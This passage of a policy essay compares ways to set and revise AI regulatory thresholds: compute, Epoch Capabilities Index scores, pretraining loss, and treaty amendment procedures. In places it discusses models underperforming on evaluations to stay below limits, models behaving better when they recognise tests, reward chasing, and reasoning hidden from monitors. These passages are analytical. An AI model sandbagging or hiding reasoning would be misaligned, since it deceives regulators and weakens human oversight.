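*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes an equivalent method: fixing the threshold in effective compute for a given year, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. California's vetoed SB 1047, as recorded in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, to the nearest $100. But there is no official index of training efficiency like the price indices that statistical agencies publish. The article adds that there is no agreed way to calculate one, because the result depends on the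 measure of performance. Effective compute would also not account for better defences, which might justify a higher threshold.

An error in the assumed rate of progress compounds. If the law divides the threshold by three each year to match expected gains, but the true gains are tenfold, the threshold will be 37 times too high after three years. If the true gains are twofold, it will be 3.4 times too low. Progress also comes in jumps. Dividing the threshold by three each year would take more than two years to account for the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training.

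The law would have to compare each model with the threshold for the year it was trained. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations in 2023 did not benefit from 2026 methods, so applying the 2026 threshold would cover it needlessly. If a developer pretrains a model in one year and post-trains it two years later, the later threshold is safer, because newer methods can improve the whole model.

### Following the largest training run

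A frontier-relative threshold is a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It suits a government that wants to monitor the leading developers, whose models are likely to show new dangers first. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run and forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would exceed it from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. They forecast that the number of models above fixed thresholds would keep rising, with a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

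The count in Kumar and Manning's forecast stays steady because they assumed that developers would keep dividing training compute among large and small runs as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest used about 90% of all training compute. If total compute doubles and the division stays the same, the largest run and those just behind it all double in size, but their number doesn't change. A steady count would help a regulator with a fixed staff. The forecast would be too low if many more companies started training at the largest scale, although it allows for some of this.

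Somebody has to know how large the largest run was. Estimates for GPT-4.5 differ about tenfold, so one-tenth of it could be either 3.8 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^26. Developers also could not tell in advance whether a planned model would be covered, because the answer depends on a rival's secrets. A regulator could collect confidential totals and publish one number each January, but a single wasteful run would still raise the threshold for everyone. (Using the fifth-largest run instead would reduce this problem.)

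A threshold set relative to the largest training run can also miss leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4.5 but used slightly less than one-tenth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5, so a threshold at one-tenth would have missed it. Such a threshold also makes little sense as a cap, because once nobody may train beyond it, the largest run stops growing and the cap stops rising.

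### How quickly the two rules diverge

Suppose the largest runs grow g-fold a year and efficiency improves e-fold. A frontier-relative threshold is then multiplied by g each year, while a threshold for constant capability is divided by e. If they start at the same number, the ratio between them after t years is:

(g × e)^t

With g = 5 and e = 3, the ratio after two years is 15^2 = 225. The effective compute of the largest runs also grows by a factor of g × e each year, so the gap between the thresholds measures how far the leading models have moved beyond the original danger. The gap closes only if progress stops or reverses.

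Current estimates of both rates are uncertain. The compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, but growth in the largest runs may have slowed recently. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, from July 2025, was 5 × 10^26 operations, and Sacks's argument in November 2026 implied about 10^27 for leading models. These two figures suggest growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. The first row of the table keeps the illustrative rates. The other rows use efficiency gains of 2.8-fold a year (the eight-month halving time), tenfold (Ho's best guess) and twofold (the low end of his range). Both thresholds start at 10^25.

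| Growth of largest runs per year | Efficiency gain per year | Frontier-relative threshold after two years | Constant-capability threshold after two years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 225 |
| 4.5× | 2.8× | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 160 |
| 4.5× | 10× | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2,000 |
| 1.7× | 10× | 2.9 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 290 |
| 1.7× | 2× | 2.9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 12 |

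Even in the slowest case, the thresholds differ twelvefold after two years, more than the present difference between the EU's main threshold and California's. A government with both aims needs two numbers, each with its own duties. The falling threshold will become expensive to administer. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would fall to 10^23 in two years, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted more than 200 models above that level.

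### Revision in Brussels

An authority that can revise the number can respond to evidence instead of relying on a forecast. The EU gave this power to the European Commission. In the Commission's current text, Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a form of secondary law that does not reopen the Act itself.

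Under Article 97, a delegated act on the threshold takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. This is fast for a legislature, though the Commission must first consult national experts and draft the measure.

Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change the threshold, but does not specify whether each should raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability. Cheaper computing lets leading companies train larger models, which is a reason to raise a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models. The phrase "state of the art" and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, both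 favour the aim of identifying the most advanced models.

The Commission has been slow to use the power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Officials need to know what the threshold should catch before they can choose a number, so this order is awkward. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original number.

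Bertuzzi sees a conflict between adaptable rules and legal predictability. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so a sudden change could impose new duties on them for a model already in training. The Commission could avoid this by applying a new number only to runs that begin after a stated date, but the rule would then miss some models for longer.

### Revision in Sacramento

California's officials can only recommend a change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The State of California's official listing of these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none yet.

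An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' objections and replaced it with the annual recommendations.

The statute directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If that phrase refers to the models trained with the most compute, the department should consider raising the threshold as training runs grow. If it refers to the most capable models, McCandlish's disclosure about Claude models below 10^26 is a reason to lower the threshold.

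The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold that falls on a set schedule does well on the first two criteria. A threshold defined relative to the frontier does badly on all three unless the state publishes the number in advance. Any definition the department recommends must also match a federal one as far as the law's purposes allow, so a future federal threshold could matter more than the department's own analysis.

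The department's public input form closed on 1 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before McCandlish's statement. The department can still consider both, since its job under the statute includes assessing recent evidence. An ordinary bill passed in response to the January report would take effect in January 2028, although a two-thirds majority could make it effective immediately.

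A fixed annual review date still has some value. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey that found American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. The article also suggests letting an agency put a new threshold into force before taking public comments. That would save months, but officials would still have to decide what evidence justifies a change.

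Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. If that level once took 10^25 operations and a new model reached it with 5 × 10^24, the panel could halve the threshold. Ho and colleagues found this method of comparing individual models quite unreliable. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin to allow for imprecise tests. A panel should also wait until several models show a similar gain, or at least keep its first reduction small.

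### Changing a number in a treaty

Proposals for international AI agreements differ widely on the initial compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds four that specify a ban on training above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that thousandfold range equals more than six years of progress, so choosing the first number may be as hard as agreeing on how to change it.

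Ordinary treaty amendments usually bind only the countries that ratify them, which can take years. Two environmental treaties avoid this for numerical limits.

MARPOL, the shipping convention, uses tacit acceptance, which means that members accept an amendment to a technical annex unless they object. Two-thirds of the members present and voting must first adopt the amendment and set a deadline for objections, at least ten months away. The amendment fails if a third of members object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it comes into force six months after the deadline, except in countries that objected. Governments adopted the stricter sulfur limits this way in October 2008, after about three years of work, and the amendment took effect 21 months later, in July 2010.

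The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, allows members to adjust the limits on chemicals it already controls. If members cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. An adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice. In November 1992, members moved the phase-out of CFCs in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996, and the change took effect ten months later. At the same meeting they agreed to add new chemicals to the treaty, but this required an amendment that countries had to ratify, and it did not come into force until June 1994. Under the same rules, members of a compute treaty could lower its training cap quickly but would have to ratify an amendment to add a limit on inference compute.

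The table shows how much less compute a given capability would need by the end of each procedure. The EU and California rows use the time their rules allow, since neither has changed its number yet.

| Procedure | Time | Reduction with an eight-month halving time | Reduction at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, from adoption | 3–6 months | 1.3–1.7× | 1.8–3.2× |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment, 1992 | 10 months | 2.4× | 7× |
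| California, from report to ordinary law | 12 months | 2.8× | 10× |
| MARPOL amendment, 2008 | 21 months | 6× | 56× |

The Montreal procedure is fast enough to keep up with the slower estimate if the parties set each new number slightly lower than they currently need. The MARPOL procedure is too slow for single corrections. Its right to object would also be a serious flaw in a compute cap, because an objection by the United States or China would leave the largest developers free to continue.

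### Whether rivals would agree to it

A lower cap would not affect all countries equally. A country that had trained strong models under the old cap could keep using them, while one that was behind would have to catch up under the new cap. A country whose secret methods made its training three times as efficient as its rival's could match, under a cap of 3.3 × 10^23, what the rival had trained with 10^24. It might propose the lower cap for that reason, so the rival would have grounds to be suspicious of the proposal.

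The evidence for lowering the cap would be sensitive because it would have to show what the newest methods can do, and the developers that use those methods have good reason to keep them secret. Governments that regard each other as military rivals would probably share even less than Anthropic let METR publish.

Members of the Montreal Protocol also faced unequal costs, but manufacturers developed substitutes for CFCs, developing countries had later deadlines, and a fund paid many of their costs. Scher and colleagues suggest somewhat similar inducements for joining their agreement, including access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These might persuade smaller countries but would do less for the United States or China, whose main fear is that the other will gain a military advantage.

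Arms control offers a closer but discouraging precedent. New START let a joint commission change technical details in the treaty's protocol, including counting procedures, provided the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Changing the limit of 1,550 warheads would have required the United States and Russia to formally amend the treaty.

Scher and colleagues would allow the compute thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect, and they want few parties to have to approve changes so that the agreement can respond quickly. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Requiring both countries to consent would let either block a reduction that hurt it, but a country that could be outvoted after the council expanded would be less likely to join.

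Rivals might more readily accept a schedule of reductions in the original treaty, when neither knows which of them will have the better methods later. The 2008 sulfur amendment similarly set the 0.5% limit for 2020 and provided for a review of whether enough fuel would be available, with the option of waiting until 2025. In 2016 the members confirmed the 2020 date. A compute treaty could likewise lower its cap each year unless the parties agreed to stop, and let them vote on faster reductions. If the parties deadlocked, the cap would keep falling, though perhaps at the wrong rate.

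### When the threshold reaches ordinary hardware

A threshold that keeps falling eventually reaches training runs that ordinary computers can perform. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, a fifth of the proposed cap. The table shows how long a cap would take to fall from 10^24 operations to the number various hardware can perform in a year. The graphics card is assumed to have a fifth of an H100's speed.

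| Hardware | Operations in a year | Cap falls 2.8-fold a year | Cap falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 years | 8 months |
| One H100 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| One gaming graphics card | 2.5 × 10^21 | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

Faster chips would bring these dates forward. Slower progress in training methods would delay them, which is partly why Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on more efficient training. The compute cap might also slow that research, as Gundlach and colleagues expect, but the evidence conflicts. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations, calculated how many of them researchers could have developed under various compute limits, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. But if the trends it found continue, the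 median innovation that needs a significant amount of compute will take 10^24 operations by 2028, so a cap at that level might have more effect by then. The study considers limits on the total compute a researcher uses over a period, which are stricter than a limit on each training run.

Once a dangerous capability takes fewer than 2 × 10^23 operations to train, someone could train it within a year on chips that the proposed agreement does not monitor. Lowering the training cap further would achieve little unless governments also lowered the 16-chip limit. A lower chip limit would first cover university laboratories and small companies, and later people with gaming computers, whose training runs inspectors have almost no way to detect.

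## Setting limits by capability scores or training loss

A compute threshold aimed at a fixed danger has to keep falling as training becomes more efficient. A limit on capability itself could stay the same, because a model that can break into protected networks is just as dangerous whether its training took 10^26 operations or 10^24. Two proposals from November 2026 follow this reasoning, one using a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the other using its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before post-training.

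### How the index puts models on one scale

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines results from 41 benchmarks, using a statistical model that Epoch AI compares to item response theory, a method examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a model of this kind, the expected score depends on the gap between a model's ability C and a benchmark's difficulty D:

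expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. When a model's ability C equals a test's difficulty D, the expected score is 50%. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that best fit all the recorded scores. The abilities of two models given different tests can still be compared if other models were given both tests.

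The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The size of a point is also arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 200 is therefore not a third more capable than one that scores 150. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, a five-point gap equals about four months of progress.

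The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives these 90% confidence intervals for three reasoning models:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

With a limit of 145, o1 would have been clearly below it and o3 clearly above it, but nobody could have said with confidence which side Gemini 2.5 Pro was on. A rule would have to specify whether the central estimate or one end of the interval counts. Epoch AI's interval for the later Gemini 3 Pro, 151.5 to 158.4, is as wide as half a year of progress.

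Capability scores become more uncertain when a model gets nearly every question right. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a is 0.1. A model that improves from 160 to 165 raises its expected score on the benchmark from 50% to 62%, which is easy to detect. Improving from 190 to 195 raises it only from 95% to 97%, and a few badly worded questions could hide that difference. Harder benchmarks help but are difficult to make for the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

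### A commitment triggered at 205 points

The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that AI companies commit to using a quarter of their compute for safety by the time models score 205 on the ECI, and more as capabilities increase. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a plant's capital cost.

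The 205 comes from a comparison of damage. ptd puts the cost of the worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, at $700 billion, and that of the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack was GPT-6 Astra, which ptd lists at 169. An increase of five points used to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model can complete about half the time. The proposal treats each such doubling as a doubling of danger. Chernobyl cost 117 to 233 times as much as the hack, or about 6.9 to 7.9 doublings, so the calculation is:

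169 + 5 × (6.9 to 7.9) ≈ 203 to 208

ptd calls the assumption about danger heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If danger doubled every 2.5 points, the same method would give a trigger of 186 to 189, and if it doubled every ten points, 238 to 248. Nobody has measured the true rate. It would also change with the strength of banks' and hospitals' defences, which the ECI does not measure.

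The proposal's main purpose is to set a precedent, and ptd concedes that 25% looks like a bad joke so late. ptd cites a forecast that AI will be able to outperform top human experts when it scores about 210 on the index. A company could agree to the commitment and still disagree about when it applies. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes many additional private benchmarks and whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the public index and 174.6 on Anthropic's, a difference equal to nine months of progress.

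At 14 points a year, scores on the public index would rise from 169 to 205 by about the middle of 2029. Anthropic's best unreleased model had already reached 186.3 on the AECI in November 2026, and its unreleased models had gained 10.5 points in three months. At that pace they would reach 205 in the spring of 2027. A commitment therefore has to specify which version of the index it uses and whether unreleased models count.

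It also has to specify a fixed set of tests. For the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reduced the number of evaluations behind its estimate from 25 to 11, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the values on the new chart shifted slightly. The public index can shift too. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September, three points lower than the figure ptd used in November.

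An earlier plan, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), depends less on exact scores. It suggests that American companies devote minimum shares of their compute to serving outside customers (perhaps 70%) and to safety work that they publish (perhaps 25%). The government would measure capabilities, possibly with the ECI, and adjust these minimums. A three-point error in the score would then change a required percentage slightly instead of determining whether a model was legal.

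### OpenAI's proposal for limits on loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because it can give short codes to the words it expects. Pachocki thinks the many techniques for building AI products mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this one process of predicting and compressing text.

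*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the proposal. Each laboratory would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Because loss falls as models improve, each limit on loss is a floor, and laboratories would agree on a series of lower floors for later.

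OpenAI's figures give some idea of where the loss floors might be set. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November.

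Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate this would take one and a half to two and a half years. Laboratories that want a limit above that range have little time to agree on one. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.)

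A loss limit accounts for efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, such as a new method or better data that lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations. A member of METR's staff made this point in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Loss also does not saturate as benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. With a scaling-law formula, the developer can estimate loss before training starts, which is impossible for an ECI score that depends on post-training.

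Knowing what a particular loss means for safety is much harder. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. So nobody has good grounds for saying that a dangerous capability appears at a loss of 0.70 rather than 0.73 or 0.65.

### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's losses. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its best unreleased model, while OpenAI's are all above 0.7. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so these figures don't show that Anthropic is far ahead.

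A model's loss depends heavily on the text used for the test. OpenAI uses code from its own codebase, and code has many repeated names and fixed phrases that a model can easily predict. The same model would have a higher loss on poetry. A company could also make its model look better by choosing test text that resembles the training data.

The units matter because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both assign a probability of e^−200 to a passage of 1,000 characters, so they predict it equally well. One divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

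- 200 / 250 = 0.8 per token
- 200 / 200 = 1.0 per token

The second model appears 25% worse, but dividing by the number of characters gives 0.2 for both, so this problem is easy to fix if everyone agrees to do it. A shared test text is harder to arrange because it has to stay out of every company's training data. An independent body would probably have to write or collect it, keep it secret and replace it regularly.

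Companies could do without a shared scale for measuring loss if each promised not to reduce its own loss by more than, say, 5%. But the part of the loss that no model could eliminate differs between test sets, so the same percentage reduction could represent different amounts of progress at different companies. The rule would also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the rule began, so its rivals would have reason to refuse.

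### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers it a far better guide to capability than training compute, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his essay. He thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. However, he objects to using loss as a limit.

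His first point is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives Anthropic's scores for both companies' models. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
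| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's best unreleased model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A loss floor of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. Ranking models by training compute leads to a similar mistake, placing GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most.

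This objection is well supported. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. The relation between loss and capability is loose even among recent Claude models. Each 0.001 drop in loss came with 2.4 more points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but only 0.4 more between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Loss therefore accounts for better pretraining but not for the post-training gains that also weakened the link between compute and capability.

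Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Near the end of pretraining, developers normally make smaller adjustments to the weights, which lowers the loss. They could change when they do this, train partly on other objectives, switch to a design that does not predict one token at a time, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers do not pay for low pretraining loss.

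His third objection is that a floor on loss would push companies towards small pretrained models with very intensive reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, after the official loss measurement. Kaplan thinks this would be less safe, because intensive training against a flawed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and some recent incidents involved faulty tasks.

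As evidence he gave the results of automated audits of four models that went through post-training in the same batch. The scores measure misaligned behaviour, so lower is better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. A loss limit would lead companies to replace a large pretrained model with a smaller one that had more reinforcement learning and about the same ability. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effects of such a replacement, because the four models differ in ability and the effect of more reinforcement learning is not isolated.

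OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a stronger pretrained model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, where people cannot monitor it. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI found models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He replies that the models used as monitors improve too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

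Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use a pause to find better ways to train and that capability might then jump when the limit moves. The same concern applies to a compute cap, unless the cap also restricts research.

Kaplan would keep training loss as an early warning and add a capability score measured after post-training, such as the ECI. He would also track whether models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. Pachocki had already proposed combining loss with other measurements, so they mostly disagree about how much to rely on training loss.

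### Would either number last in a treaty?

Both measures have exact formulas, but a treaty would have to settle many details to use either. For loss, it would have to specify the test text, the unit and the moment when pretraining ends. For the ECI, it would have to specify the benchmarks, the version of the statistical model, and the tools and thinking time each model gets. Anthropic's comparison tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations, which is a reason to distrust small gaps between the companies' scores.

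Outsiders can measure a released model's ECI without its developer's help. To measure an unreleased model's ECI, they need access to the model, and to measure loss, they need access to the version from before post-training, which companies often never release. A domestic law or a voluntary agreement can give evaluators this access inside a company. A treaty between two rival governments would require them to let foreign inspectors test their most advanced models, including military ones. The treaty would still need compute limits to find undeclared models, because a low loss doesn't leave physical traces as a large training run does.

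Neither capability scores nor training loss has the fixed relation to harm that sulfur has. The ECI is more closely related to harm than loss is because it measures what the finished model can do, but it averages over many skills. If developers shifted their training from mathematics towards hacking, later models with a score of 180 could be more dangerous than earlier ones with the same score. Regulators would need separate tests for specific dangers to detect the change.

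A limit on capability scores or training loss would need less frequent revision than a compute threshold, since it would not have to fall merely because training becomes more efficient. But when Epoch AI replaces saturated benchmarks, or an independent body replaces a secret text that has leaked, someone has to re-test older models to find where the old limit lies on the new scale. Rival governments could dispute that conversion as bitterly as the United States and the Soviet Union disputed the correction for geology.

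### When a low score pays

Companies now want high scores, and users of benchmarks worry that scores are inflated. If scores set a limit, a company with a model close to it would want a lower score, and users would worry that scores are deflated. Under ptd's commitment, a company that scored 204 instead of 206 could delay moving a quarter of its compute to safety.

A small deception could be enough to keep a model under a capability limit. In the earlier example of a benchmark with a difficulty of 160, a model that answers 97% of questions correctly and one that answers 95% differ by five points of ability. A developer could therefore lower its model's estimated ability by five points by making it fail two more questions in every hundred on each such benchmark. It could get the same effect without instructing the model to fail, by giving it less time to think or poorer tools.

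Kaplan argues that manipulating capability scores is harder than manipulating loss, because a company has to either make its product worse and lose customers, or lie about the product, which auditors can detect. He is right about models on sale, because a regulator can test the version that customers use and hold the company to the performance it advertises. The argument is weaker for unreleased models, which matter most to people who want to slow the automation of AI research. Customers don't see these models, so a company could test one with poor tools for the official score while its own researchers used it with good ones.

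The private benchmarks that Lifland and colleagues recommend would stop developers from training a model for particular questions, but a company could still deliberately make its model score below its ability. To detect this, an evaluator would have to test the model with the same tools the company's researchers use and compare the result with the official score. Models that recognise tests are a further difficulty, since they might underperform without anyone at the company intending it.

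Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule for the use of AI in AI research that doesn't require a capability score: companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Evaluators would need to check when training finished and which model the researchers were using, and a company could not gain by making the model look weak. Nine months corresponds to about ten points of progress at 14 points a year, but about 30 at the pace of Anthropic's unreleased models in the autumn of 2026. The same delay would therefore hold back far more capability if progress sped up.

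## Using compute to decide which models are tested

Regulators can learn a model's training compute early and cheaply, but they cannot tell from it whether the model is dangerous. Capability evaluations can reveal dangerous abilities, but they come later and cost more. In a two-stage design, any model above a fairly low compute threshold has to undergo evaluations, and the results determine what its developer must do next.

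Heim and Koessler recommended this design in 2024. They accepted that capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute, but argued that regulators can't apply evaluations early and easily enough to use them as an initial filter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that someone may already have stolen a model by the time people discover what it can do.

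### From a planned run to a decision

Suppose a company in Paris plans a model with 250 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The 6ND formula gives 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's main threshold. A two-stage law built on the EU's present rules might work like this:

1. The company notifies the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the threshold. It describes the tests it plans and how it will protect the weights.
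2. The Commission's AI Office reviews the plan, perhaps with outside experts. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve such runs in advance.
3. The company trains the model under strict security and tests saved versions along the way. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based on compute alone, provided the regulator can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary.
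4. When training ends, the company's staff and an outside evaluator test the model with its safeguards off, to find out what it could do for someone who got past them.
5. The AI Office compares the results with a list of dangerous capabilities. If the tests give good evidence that the model has none of them, the precautions end. If it can break into well-defended networks, the company has to restrict access and keep its security tight. If the tests leave the question open, the precautions stay.
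6. The company repeats the tests after release, as people build better tools around the model.

European law already covers much of this. The company must notify the Commission and evaluate its model, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. However, the law has no official list of capabilities like the one in step 5. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that companies still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing.

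### Where to put the first threshold

An invented example shows what a regulator gains and loses by moving the compute threshold. Developers train 100 models in a year, and five of them have a dangerous capability:

| Training compute | Models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^24 | 40 | 1 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 30 | 1 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 22 | 2 |
| Above 10^26 | 8 | 1 |

Testing a model costs $2 million. The tests detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5% of the time. On average, the results are:

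| Compute threshold | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 8 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 | $16 million |
| 10^25 | 30 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | $60 million |
| 10^24 | 60 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | $120 million |
| None | 100 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 | $200 million |

Each further cut to the compute threshold for testing raises the cost per dangerous model found. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 finds 1.6 more dangerous models for $44 million, or about $28 million each. Lowering it again to 10^24 costs $75 million per additional dangerous model found, and testing every model raises that to $100 million. Even then, testing would pay for itself if finding a dangerous model had a one-in-ten chance of preventing $1 billion in damage.

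The second stage, testing, spares most harmless models the heaviest duties. If every model above 10^25 automatically had these duties, 27 harmless models would have them, compared with 1.4 when tests decide. But the regulator also releases some dangerous models that an automatic trigger would have kept under control, because the tests miss an average of 0.6 of the three above 10^25.

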